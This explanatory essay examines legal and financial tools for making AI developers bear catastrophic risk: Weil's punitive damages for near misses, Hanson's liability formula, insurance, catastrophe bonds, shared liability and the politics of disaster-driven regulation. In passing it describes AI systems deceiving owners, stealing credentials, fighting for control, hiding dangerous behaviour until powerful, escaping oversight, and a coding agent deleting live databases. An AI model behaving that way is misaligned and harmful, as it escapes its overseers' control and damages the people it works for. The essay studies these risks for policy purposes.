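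A court would calculate relative elasticity by dividing the elasticity of the victim's harm by the average for all payable harms. This directs the money to the most relevant cases but doesn't reduce the total when none of the cases is very relevant. If every payable harm had an elasticity of 0.1, each would have a relative elasticity of 1, and the developer would still owe the full amount.

### Why Weil wants strict liability as well

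A victim must prove that the developer is liable before getting punitive damages. In an interview with AXRP, Weil says he expects negligence claims to fail in many AI cases. His reason is that nobody yet knows how to make a very capable system reliably safe, so victims will struggle to name the precaution the developer should have taken.

Courts also ask only narrow questions in negligence cases. When a driver hits a pedestrian, they ask whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether his trip was worth the risk or whether he needed such a heavy car. Similarly, they are unlikely to ask whether a developer should have released its system at all. Weil wants developers to consider waiting six months for better safety tools if they see a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. Strict liability would give them a reason to wait and to look for new precautions.

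He thinks courts could do this by treating the training and release of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. Ramakrishnan doubts it. Courts usually require the danger to come from the activity itself rather than its misuse, and they may refuse to apply the doctrine once an activity becomes common, as building powerful models may soon be. A legislature could override these rules, but it would still have to decide which abilities count. A model that can attack a power grid on its own seems an easy case, but one that finds flaws in sophisticated software is harder, since defenders need that ability as much as attackers do.

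Ramakrishnan's larger objection is that strict liability ignores such benefits to outsiders. Weil replies that governments can subsidise the benefits directly, without letting developers impose risks on other people for free. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that strict liability could also harm the people it is meant to protect by making insurance against injury much more expensive.

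### The worked example with near misses

In the worked example, the catastrophe adds $10 billion a year to expected harm, but the developer expects to pay only $100 million of that, leaving $9.9 billion a year unpaid. Suppose each $1 billion failure is a near miss for the catastrophe. These failures have a 5% chance of happening each year, so to cover that gap, the punitive damages for each one would have to be $9.9 billion ÷ 0.05, or $198 billion. That is 198 times the actual loss and about twice what the developer has.

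The more often near misses happen, the less each one has to cost:

| Chance of a near miss each year | Punitive damages needed | Punitive damages the developer can pay | Share of the $9.9 billion it is charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $990 billion | $99 billion | 10% |
| 5% | $198 billion | $99 billion | 50% |
| 10% | $99 billion | $99 billion | 100% |
| 20% | $49.5 billion | $49.5 billion | 100% |

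The developer has $100 billion and owes the first $1 billion as compensation, so it can pay the full charge only if near misses have at least a 10% chance of happening each year. Even at 10%, one near miss would take everything it owns. If the chance is lower, the developer can't pay for the near miss, just as it couldn't pay for the disaster, which is the problem the proposal was designed to solve.

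Half the charge would still change the developer's behaviour. At 5%, its expected liability would rise from $150 million a year to $5.1 billion. The $1 billion precaution that halves both risks would cut that liability by $2.55 billion, so the developer would buy the precaution it refused under ordinary damages.

The clinical trial example doesn't divide damages by the chance of a near miss. If the trial had only a 5% chance of going wrong in this way, and the company would owe $2 billion if it did, the company would expect to pay only $100 million for a $2 billion risk. Weil's formula avoids this shortfall if the victim's share is based on the payable harm expected at release. But he suggests that juries could instead estimate how much payable harm the system actually did. In the worked example, they would then award $9.9 billion after each near miss, and the developer would expect to pay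 only $495 million a year.

### Hanson's formula

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar proposal in his blog post *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself extremely fast, its values change, and its owners notice nothing wrong until it can resist them. Hanson worries about this less than some people do. But because the scenario requires so many things to go wrong together, he expects there to be many near misses for every disaster. He wanted a policy that would help a lot if the danger is large and cost little if it is small, and suggested strict liability, compulsory insurance and this formula:

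D = (M + H) × F^N

- D is the damages the owner of the AI system owes.
- H is the harm the victims suffered.
- M is a fixed sum, greater than zero, which keeps the damages substantial when the actual harm was tiny.
- F is a multiplier, greater than one.
- N is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm.

The conditions are that the AI system was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceived people, had owners who monitored it negligently, had values that changed greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole property from people other than its owners.

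Hanson leaves the values of M and F open. Suppose M is $10 million and F is 2, and an agent with a wide scope of tasks and negligent owners closes a hospital at a cost of $50 million. Three conditions apply, so D is $60 million × 2³, or $480 million. If the agent had also deceived its owners and stolen passwords to get into the hospital's systems, five conditions would apply, and D would be $60 million × 2⁵, or $1.92 billion. Setting F at 3 instead of 2 would raise that to $14.58 billion.

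A court could use this formula without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, but whoever chose F would in effect be guessing how serious the danger is. In his AXRP interview, Weil objects that the formula gives every condition equal weight, so negligent monitoring doubles the damages just as an AI system's fight for control does. He adds that several conditions are matters of degree, so juries would keep much of the discretion that Hanson wanted to remove. Weil would still welcome a formula with quantities that jurors could estimate easily, and he thinks a legislature could write a good one into law.

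Both proposals could pay victims far more than they lost, and a person who can collect $20 million for a $100,000 injury has less reason to avoid it. Weil discusses diverting part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. Hanson added a note in June 2024 saying that victims shouldn't get much more than D and that the rest should go to a wider group. He probably meant H, since D is the whole award.

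### Whether juries can price a catastrophe

A small change in the estimated probability of extinction can change the award by hundreds of billions of dollars. American regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that value, the deaths of 8 billion people would come to $80 quadrillion, and damages for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be $80 billion. If the jury put the chance at one in 10 million, the award would be $8 billion, and at one in 100,000 it would be $800 billion. Jurors would hear from expert witnesses, who disagree widely about the probability.

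In almost every American state, the relatives of someone who dies can sue for their own losses, but nobody can sue for the value of the life to the person who died. Weil points out that if a court applied this rule literally, the damages for a quick and painless human extinction would be zero, because no relatives would be left. He doubts that any court persuaded by the rest of his argument would apply it that way, but he would like states to change the rule.

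His main reply to doubts about juries is that they only need to be roughly right on average, because developers respond to the payment they expect. The worked example partly supports him. If the jury awarded $39.6 billion after each near miss, a fifth of the correct amount, the $1 billion precaution would still save the developer slightly more than it costs. If the jury awarded a tenth of the correct amount, the developer would not take the precaution.

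Being right on average may be difficult, though. People who know that something went wrong tend to overestimate how likely it was, as the experiment with the child in the bath showed. Weil's formula is meant to guard against this by letting specialists use the failure to decide which scenarios to study, but not to raise their probability estimates. Jurors who have just heard how an AI system deceived 100 patients may find it hard to keep to that distinction. Trout expects the estimates to be improvised and inconsistent, and to ignore much of what experts and developers know.

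Weil also argues that regulators face a harder version of the same problem, since they have to judge the risk before anything has failed. But they don't need such a precise answer. In the worked example, the $1 billion precaution is worthwhile if the annual chance of catastrophe is above about 1 in 5,000. A regulator that was sure the chance was higher than that could require the precaution, while a jury would still have to put a dollar figure on the risk.

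### Constitutional limits

Punitive damages are 200 times the compensation in the clinical trial and 198 times in the worked example, far above the single-digit ratios that the State Farm ruling generally permits. If courts limited punitive damages to nine times the actual loss, the developer in the worked example would pay $9 billion in punitive damages after each near miss. Its expected liability would be $600 million a year. The precaution would reduce that by $300 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so the developer would again refuse to take it.

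Weil's award may face obstacles besides the ratio. The State Farm ruling also counts against punishing a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and nearly all of the award would be for such harm, which never happened. A 0.2% chance of catastrophe also would not easily qualify as potential harm that was likely to result.

Weil would also drop the usual requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages, because compensation alone can be too low to deter a developer, whether it is careful or reckless. He acknowledges that many people see punitive damages as an expression of disapproval and think it wrong to punish someone who did nothing blameworthy. Under his proposal, a developer that took every known precaution could lose $100 billion over a failure that did $1 billion of harm.

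Weil told AXRP that courts were unlikely to make this change and that he had more hope for legislation. A state legislature can abolish the malice requirement, and a statute would give developers advance notice, which might answer part of the constitutional objection. Trout still thinks such awards could violate the right to due process.

### Reasons to hide a near miss

A developer that expects to lose $100 billion after a near miss will try hard to hide it. Many victims wouldn't know that an AI system had hurt them unless the developer told them. Others might accept a generous private settlement. Suppose half of the $2 billion in punitive damages in the clinical trial case would go to a safety fund. If the victims won in court, they would get about $1 billion and the company would lose about $2 billion. Both sides would do better with a confidential settlement of $1.5 billion, but other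 developers would learn nothing from the failure.

The proposal could also discourage research, as Ramakrishnan says of liability in general, because the award depends partly on what the developer knew. The phrase "should have known" partly guards against this, since a jury could hold a company responsible for tests it avoided. But if nobody has run those tests, the victims' experts will struggle to show what the tests would have found.

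Trout adds that developers may not know how to respond to such awards even if they want to. They can't clearly tell from a large verdict over a drug trial which research would make a catastrophe less likely, so they might find it safer to spend the money on lawyers. He would prefer the government to charge developers a fee in advance, based on their risks.

### Removing the warning and keeping the danger

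Weil's proposal also creates a risk that developers will prevent the near misses without making the catastrophe any less likely. Under ordinary damages, the developer already made the wrong choice, because eliminating the $1 billion failure saved it $50 million a year, while cutting the risk of the catastrophe by 40% saved it $40 million. If each near miss costs the developer all its $100 billion, eliminating the failure saves $5 billion a year, a hundred times as much as before, while reducing the risk of the catastrophe still saves only $40 million.

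The formula is supposed to prevent this. If a developer halves the chance of near misses without changing the chance of the catastrophe, each remaining near miss accounts for twice as large a share of the payable harm. The punitive damages for each one then double, from $198 billion to $396 billion in the worked example, so the developer saves nothing on them. But the developer can't pay even the first amount, so it would still halve its expected payments. The formula also fails if the developer eliminates near misses, an exception that Weil's post acknowledges.

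A developer would find it harder to cheat this way if near misses were frequent, varied and small enough to pay for. A jury could also make cheating harder by looking closely at elasticity, if some payable harms are much more relevant to the catastrophe than others. If all near misses are of one kind, every case has the average elasticity, and the formula gives the same result however weakly those near misses are connected to the catastrophe.

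### Disasters that give no warning

Some catastrophes may not produce near misses. An AI system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe would do no earlier harm for anyone to sue over. If developers are confident that a disaster would happen this way, the proposal gives them no reason to prevent it. Weil told AXRP that this was a real concern and that other policies would have to deal with such threats. Trout also warns that smaller harms connected to the uninsurable ones might be hard to find.

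Weil is still fairly hopeful that there will be warnings. Some AI systems, like the one that ran the drug trial, may have narrow or short-term goals that don't depend on avoiding detection afterwards. Others may try to escape human control too early and fail, perhaps after defrauding people online to gain resources. Even if one system gives no warning, a slightly different one might, and a developer can't be sure in advance which kind it has built.

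Weil also says that the penalty could deter developers without a near miss ever happening. If a statute made the penalty clear, the fear of a near miss would be enough, and developers might become so careful that no court ever imposed it. This is true in principle, but the fear depends on developers' own estimates of the risk, and those who dismiss the danger of a catastrophe will probably dismiss that of a near miss too. Weil would therefore also require developers to buy liability insurance, which brings in an insurer with its own money at risk.

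### How far the idea has spread

Weil doesn't expect quick success. He notes that courts haven't adopted Polinsky and Shavell's theory of punitive damages, although Polinsky and Shavell are much more prominent than he is. When legislatures change the law on lawsuits, they nearly always make suing harder. In 2024 he was discussing parts of his plan with state legislators, many of whom feared the technology industry's lobbyists. He hopes that a future crisis will lead politicians to consider bans on advanced AI, and that making developers pay for their risks will then look moderate.

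Other researchers have taken up the idea. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024), a report on AI and American insurance markets, recommends expanding punitive damages to deal with catastrophic, uninsurable risks. Weil was still making the case in a February 2026 talk, which Harvard Law School announced in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). Ramakrishnan lists his article as forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027, under the new title *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*.

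Strict liability, which Weil considers the easier change, appears in draft legislation, including Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act and a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The model bill would let victims sue as a group within six years of discovering their injury, and would stop developers from using contracts to pass the cost to others. These provisions would make it easier to collect damages for harm that has happened, but making developers pay for a catastrophe they only risked would take a further change in the law.

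## Collecting for catastrophe in advance through insurance, bonds and shared liability

Weil's penalty works only if a near miss happens and the developer can afford the award. Charging developers for the risk before any harm occurs avoids both problems, because the charge doesn't depend on a near miss and developers will have paid it even if they wouldn't survive a disaster.

In the worked example, the developer leaves $9.9 billion a year of expected harm unpaid. If the government charged the developer that amount annually and lowered the fee as the risk fell, the $1 billion precaution that halves both risks would save it $4.95 billion a year in fees. The developer would then take the precaution without waiting for a near miss or lawsuit. If its product earned only $1 billion a year, it would withdraw the product, which is also the right result on these figures.

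The fee gives the developer the right incentives, but it wouldn't raise enough to compensate the victims. If the catastrophe came after ten years, the government would have collected $99 billion towards a $10 trillion loss. A design can therefore make developers careful without compensating victims, or the reverse.

| Design | What the developer pays beforehand | Who sets the price | Who pays victims what the developer can't |
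|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Premiums | An insurer | The insurer, up to a limit |
| Government indemnity | A fee for each large training run | The government, using a survey of experts | The government |
| Catastrophe bonds | Interest to investors | Investors, using a safety index | A fund that investors have already filled |
| Shared liability | Nothing | A formula in the law | Rival developers |

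### Compulsory liability insurance

Under this design, a developer must buy liability insurance before operating. The insurer examines the company, sets the premium and, after a disaster, pays victims up to a fixed limit.

Insurance can make accidents more likely because a company may take less care if somebody else will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard. But insurers lose money on accidents, so they inspect their customers, charge risky ones more, make them pay part of any loss and refuse to cover the worst. Trout reviewed research on many industries to find when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. In the pollution studies he cites, insurance against small, frequent leaks sometimes increased the harm, while insurance against catastrophes such as oil spills appeared to reduce it.

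He concludes that insurers do most to reduce risk under these conditions:

- A few large companies hold large policies, so it pays to study each one closely. People in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones.
- The insurer specialises in the industry. Ideally it is a mutual, meaning that its policyholders own it.
- One insurer has most of the market, so competitors can't lure away customers it has made safer.
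- Liability is clear and strict. Otherwise an insurer may find it cheaper to help a customer hide evidence than to prevent accidents.

A law that made every AI business carry a $100 million policy would meet few of these conditions. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could, and the largest companies would use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Trout would ban captives and require only the few most advanced developers to insure, for about $2 billion or more each, against specific catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Based on his conversations with insurers, he expects them to charge 6% to 10% of the limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and probably not to offer much more than $500 million. Governments would therefore have to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to force insurers into a joint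 pool if the developers didn't.

Even $2 billion of coverage is tiny compared with the catastrophe in the worked example. If the policy paid out only after the developer had lost its own $100 billion, the insurer's expected loss would be $2 million a year. The precaution would save the insurer $1 million a year, so it would have little reason to insist that the developer spend $1 billion on it. Like a developer with limited assets, an insurer with a capped policy pays nothing extra once the damage exceeds the most it can be made to pay.

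Trout's argument relies more on other benefits. Insurers have experience with rare disasters and are less prone to optimism than start-up founders. A mutual could also pay for safety research that would help all its members but that none would fund alone.

### What insurers covered in 2026

Many insurers spent 2026 removing AI coverage from their policies. Older liability policies often covered AI accidents because nothing in them excluded AI. In January, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, published clauses that exclude injuries and property damage arising from generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports that many leading insurers have filed to adopt them. The insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion covering any use of AI by anyone.

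By November such exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). But *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market in which most insurers' policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes the head of the insurance broker Marsh warning that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

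By contrast, Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that leading cyber insurers now explicitly cover security failures caused by AI. But the limits on AI claims are often low, so a customer with $5 million of cover might get only $500,000.

These policies also tend to be written for break-ins. In April 2026 a coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted its live databases and backups in nine seconds, using a credential that gave the agent too much access. There was no intruder, so a typical cyber policy might not pay. The hospital whose own agent deleted its records could face the same problem.

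*When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an article by the British law firm Stewarts, suggests that a company attacked by someone else's AI agents, as Hugging Face was, could often claim on its cyber policy, but the agents' developer might struggle to claim on its own policy.

By 2025 a few companies were selling insurance designed for AI, including Armilla, Testudo, the reinsurer Munich Re and Trout's own employer. Most businesses haven't bought any, according to Erin Kenneally, who was interviewed for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026). Her company supplies insurers with evidence about AI risks. Catastrophes remain almost entirely uninsured. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

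### A government fee set by surveying experts

Trout's earlier proposal involves no private insurers. Developers would have to pay the government a fee for each training run that uses more than a certain amount of computing power. In return, the government would indemnify them by paying for disasters too large for anyone to insure. Officials would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate its probability in a regular survey.

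Nobody can check the experts' answers unless a disaster happens, so Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum to encourage honesty. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer it. Experts earn a bonus if their answer is more common than the group predicted.

Suppose experts are asked whether a model of a certain size has more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster. They predict that 20% of their group will say yes, but 30% do. Those who said yes earn a bonus, while those who said no lose a little because their answer was less common than predicted.

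The method works because what people know affects what they expect others to think. An expert who has seen worrying test results will guess that some colleagues have seen similar ones, while experts who haven't will expect fewer people to be worried. The worried expert can therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts, and will earn the most, on average, by answering honestly. This holds only if most of the other experts answer honestly too.

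Developers have a strong reason to lie. In the worked example, a developer that got the survey's estimate halved would save $4.95 billion a year. Trout suggests paying larger bonuses, or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. But a developer whose answers affected only its competitors' fees might exaggerate the danger to raise those fees. Trout would also have independent experts greatly outnumber developers, fine anyone who colludes and reward whistleblowers.

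Trout criticises the fees that the American government charged nuclear operators for a similar indemnity. The fees depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator saved nothing by running its plant more safely. His own fee would have the same weakness if it depended only on computing power. To reward the $1 billion precaution, the survey would have to produce a separate risk estimate for each developer.

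The government could spend some of the fees on safety research. Trout recommends a matching formula called quadratic financing, which favours projects that several developers support. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would raise the total to $16 million, but it would add nothing to $4 million from a single developer.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Reti and Weil propose similar bonds for AI:

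1. A developer sets up a separate company, which sells bonds to investors and keeps their money in safe assets.
2. The developer pays the investors interest for taking the risk. It pays less if an independent index rates its safety practices highly.
3. If a disaster of a defined kind happens, some or all of the money goes towards compensation, and the investors lose it.
4. If no such disaster happens before the bonds expire, the investors get their money back.

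The definition of a disaster affects how quickly and accurately the fund pays. If the fund waits for a court to award damages, it will pay accurately but slowly. If it pays whenever a measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining access to too many resources, it will pay quickly but perhaps for the wrong events. Reti and Weil suggest combining the two, so that the event freezes the money and a court's finding of liability releases it.

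Reti and Weil estimate that investors in the bonds would lose 2% of their money in an average year and would want interest of 10% to 14% because the risk is so hard to measure. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million. They think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, for example if regulators made the bonds compulsory.

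The main advantage is that the money is already there when the disaster happens. But $500 million is only 0.005% of $10 trillion. The incentive to be careful is also weak, because even a safety rating that cut a developer's interest to zero would save it only $10 million a year, 1% of the cost of the precaution.

The bonds might be more useful as a source of information. Reti and Weil say that if nobody would buy them at a plausible price, the danger may be greater than developers or regulators have assumed. A lack of buyers could also mean that investors dislike a risk they don't understand.

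### Making rival developers pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a developer can't pay for a catastrophe, its competitors should pay the rest. He models this on the state funds through which American insurers cover the customers of an insurer that fails. Each competitor would pay according to its riskiness, estimated from figures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

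Friedman hopes developers would then watch each other. They might agree on audits and share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour, which they now have little reason to develop because competitors can copy them. He would exempt such agreements from competition law if necessary.

Suppose five identical developers each have $100 billion. Together they could pay $500 billion, or 5% of a $10 trillion loss, while one alone could pay only 1%. But the developer that causes the catastrophe still loses only its own $100 billion, so sharing liability gives it no more direct reason to be careful.

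Any extra pressure has to come from the other four. If the developer took the $1 billion precaution, each of them would save an expected $50 million a year, or $200 million in total. The developer would save $75 million. Even if all five shared the cost, they would pay $1 billion to save $275 million. Shared liability would do more to prevent a catastrophe costing a few hundred billion dollars, which the industry could pay for in full.

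### The Price-Anderson Act

The American nuclear industry has combined insurance, shared liability and a government role for decades. Electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which requires operators to insure but limits what they owe. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sets out the current layers:

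- The plant's owner buys $500 million of private insurance against harm outside the plant.
- If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge.
- The two layers come to just over $16 billion. Above that, the industry owes nothing more and Congress decides what to do.

The second layer resembles Friedman's proposal. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), reactor owners would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor toward it each year, so victims could wait more than six years for the full amount. The Act doesn't specify where any money above the cap would come from. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065 (Morgan Lewis, *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework*, 2024).

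The largest payout followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the NRC says the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The claims were for evacuation, living expenses and lost wages, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *In Quake’s Wake, Revelations About Nuclear Insurance*. All the money came from the first layer, which was $140 million at the time. No accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how well it would work.

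Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of an accident. EBSCO, a reference publisher, also reports complaints that it protects owners even if they were negligent, and that the money wouldn't cover a large accident. But the American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54* says the Act has benefited the public at "minimal cost to the taxpayer".

The small payouts so far don't settle this dispute, because a free promise to cover rare disasters is valuable even in years when none happens. The Congressional Research Service (2018) reports that the industry considers the caps a prerequisite for building new reactors, which suggests they are worth a lot to it. Their exact value depends on the probability of an accident costing more than $16 billion, which is hard to estimate.

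The Act also provides some evidence that shared liability doesn't quickly make competitors watch each other. Trout points out that reactor owners have had to cover each other's largest losses since 1975, but set up a mutual insurer and an effective inspection body only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Four years is a short trial, however.

### Wrong prices and simultaneous losses

Insurers have sometimes judged rare risks better than governments. A 1981 study worked out from nuclear premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of operating a reactor, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. Trout cites a 1992 review of actual accidents that found the insurers' figure more accurate. But before 11 September 2001, insurers typically covered terrorism at no extra charge. Trout concludes that insurers do fairly well with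 dangers they know about but can't measure precisely, and badly with dangers they haven't thought of; AI may present both kinds.

A fee based on a survey, like a jury's award, can persuade the developer to take the precaution even if the amount is quite inaccurate. Friedman's formula has a different weakness. It uses computing power, model size and revenue, which reflect a developer's size more than its care, so a careful large company could owe more than a reckless small one.

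Insurers also depend on their customers not all having accidents at once, but thousands of businesses may use the same AI model. Infosecurity Magazine cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon who said the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's mistake.

A catastrophe would probably also make the shares of every AI company fall. Bondholders would want more interest because they would lose money on the bonds just as their other investments were falling, but the money already in the fund would be safe. Under shared liability, no money is set aside, so if the five developers lost half their value after a disaster, their combined $500 billion would shrink to $250 billion just as victims needed it. A government can borrow and raise taxes, so it is in the best position to pay when companies and investors are losing money.

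### Moral hazard and harms that money can't repair

Each design could also make developers less careful. An insurer can respond by inspecting them and making them pay part of each loss. Under the government scheme, the fee scale would stay fixed until the next survey, so a developer that became careless after paying would save money in the meantime. A bond that pays out when industry-wide losses reach a set level could let one careless developer spread the cost of its failures among the others.

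Friedman's main proposal is to make competitors pay only after the responsible developer has paid all it can. He worries that this could destroy a company on the verge of a safety breakthrough or let less scrupulous buyers acquire its technology. One alternative is to have competitors pay earlier and treat their contribution as a loan to the developer.

None of the designs could compensate anyone for human extinction. Insurance, bonds and shared liability also do little to deter it, because they charge developers only for damages that someone could pay afterwards. The government fee could deter it, because developers pay the fee before any catastrophe. For extinction, the fee would be a tax on risk, since the government could never pay the compensation it promised.

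The fee for a one-in-a-million annual chance of extinction would be $80 billion a year, equal to the damages under Weil's proposal. A developer that could afford the fee would be free to take the risk, even if most of the people it endangered would have refused any payment to accept it. Lawmakers may prefer to set a limit on such risks that no developer can pay to exceed.

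## Whether disasters bring regulation

A legislature would have to pass any limit on catastrophic risk, insurance requirement or fee on developers. In the history of nuclear accidents, oil spills and epidemics, some disasters led to new rules within months, but some of the deadliest changed little. This record only partly supports the common expectation that a serious enough disaster would make legislatures act.

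### How a disaster reaches lawmakers

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of how policy changes in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three things that develop more or less separately: officials come to see some situations as problems; specialists work out proposals, sometimes years before anybody wants them; and elections, lobbying and the public mood change what politicians are willing to do. When all three come together, a large change in policy becomes possible. Kingdon called this opportunity a policy window. It closes quickly, so somebody has to be ready to push a proposal through.

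Statistics can show that a problem exists, but Kingdon thought it often took a crisis, which he called a focusing event, to get policymakers' attention. A disaster can force a problem onto the agenda, but legislators still need a workable bill and enough votes to pass it.

Thomas Birkland later made the idea precise enough to test. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that his definition requires an event to be sudden and fairly rare, to do harm or reveal possible future harm, and to concentrate that harm in a particular place or group. The public and policymakers must also learn of it at almost the same time. A near miss can meet this definition. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will hold people's attention.

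Birkland's data show that disasters attract attention much more easily than they change the law. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Interest groups often responded by trying to widen or contain the debate. In his model, as set out in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, deaths and damage are one of five influences on attention, along with media coverage, the scope of the disaster, how many groups speak up, and attitudes towards existing policy.

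The slides also summarise testimony to Congress. Disaster relief was the main subject of testimony about specific earthquakes, while the federal programme for reducing earthquake damage was the main subject of other earthquake testimony. For hurricanes, relief was the main subject whether or not the testimony was about a specific storm. Lawmakers who have just seen a disaster may therefore hear more about paying for it than about preventing the next one.

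The evidence doesn't give a single figure for how often disasters change policy. DeLeo, Birkland and colleagues report that many disasters fail to produce serious pressure for change, and that one-off events seldom create an opportunity for it by themselves. Even a new law may do little more than send extra money to existing programmes. School shootings in America attract enormous attention but don't often change policy, partly because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem.

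### Severity and response in seven cases

| Event | Harm | Main rules that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No deaths at the time | Stricter American rules on training and emergency planning |
| Ozone hole, reported in 1985 | Mostly expected future harm | A binding treaty in 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 deaths within months, and fallout across Europe | Two international conventions within five months |
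| Piper Alpha, 1988 | 167 deaths | A new British system for regulating offshore oil |
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | 11 million gallons of oil spilled | The American Oil Pollution Act of 1990 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | The same top accident rating as Chernobyl | A non-binding international plan |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Millions of deaths | Mostly relief laws in America at first, and a limited global agreement in 2025 |

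At Three Mile Island, a cooling failure and operators' mistakes partly melted a reactor's core. Very little radiation escaped, but officials contradicted one another and about 140,000 people left their homes. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days before the accident. A presidential commission investigated, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its rules, and the industry set up its own inspection body that year. Other countries sent observers and reviewed their own plants, but no treaty followed. No significant harm had crossed a border, and the United States could correct its own regulatory failures.

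Chernobyl was different because the fallout spread across Europe. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected it two days after the explosion, before the Soviet government had admitted the accident. No treaty required countries to warn their neighbours of such an accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had the experts to draft one, the Soviet Union was already a member, and the agency had published voluntary guidelines on the subject in 1984 and 1985. By September governments had adopted one convention on early warning and another on emergency help, though neither set safety standards for reactors.

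After Fukushima, the IAEA's members agreed only on a voluntary action plan. One likely reason is that the conventions written after Chernobyl already covered warning and assistance, so Fukushima didn't expose as obvious a gap in international law as Chernobyl had. National governments did more. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, and Germany decided to close its nuclear plants.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, followed a measurement of damage to that layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Chemical companies fought regulation for a decade. In May 1985, just after governments had signed a framework convention with few firm duties, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years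 later the Montreal Protocol set binding limits on the chemicals. By then DuPont, a leading producer, supported limits because it expected to profit from substitutes. Countries have since phased out about 98% of the chemicals the treaty controls, compared with 1990 levels.

Deaths can bring new rules too. *Risky Artificial Intelligence* (Lupo, 2023) describes the fatal explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, after a failure of communication between shifts. Britain moved responsibility for offshore safety from its energy ministry to its workplace safety regulator, because the ministry also wanted to keep production up. Operators then had to make a safety case for each installation, based on an analysis of its risks. Norway already had a similar system, so Britain didn't have to invent one.

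The Exxon Valdez spill, which led to the punitive damages case, also ended a long deadlock in Congress over oil pollution. DeLeo and colleagues credit the resulting Oil Pollution Act of 1990 with substantially changing how America prevents and responds to spills. As with Piper Alpha, the disaster gave lawmakers a reason to adopt existing ideas.

### Why COVID-19 brought more relief than prevention

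COVID-19 was far deadlier than any of these accidents. By the third quarter of 2020, Congress had passed eleven laws in response, including an economic relief package of about $2 trillion. DeLeo and colleagues found that these laws paid for relief, testing and care, or loosened the rules of existing programmes, but none was meant to prevent another pandemic. Their evidence covers only the first months of the crisis, and they expected larger reforms once it passed.

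They think the length of the crisis was part of the problem. After a hurricane ends, lawmakers can ask what went wrong. During the pandemic, Congress had to keep dealing with new harm while many of its members worked from home.

Governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which the World Health Organization's members adopted in 2025 without the United States. The agreement cannot be directly enforced, and important terms for sharing virus samples were left to later negotiations. By contrast, the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2004, which killed fewer than 800 people, led to a major revision of the international rules on reporting outbreaks. That revision introduced the requirement to report even a single case of smallpox.

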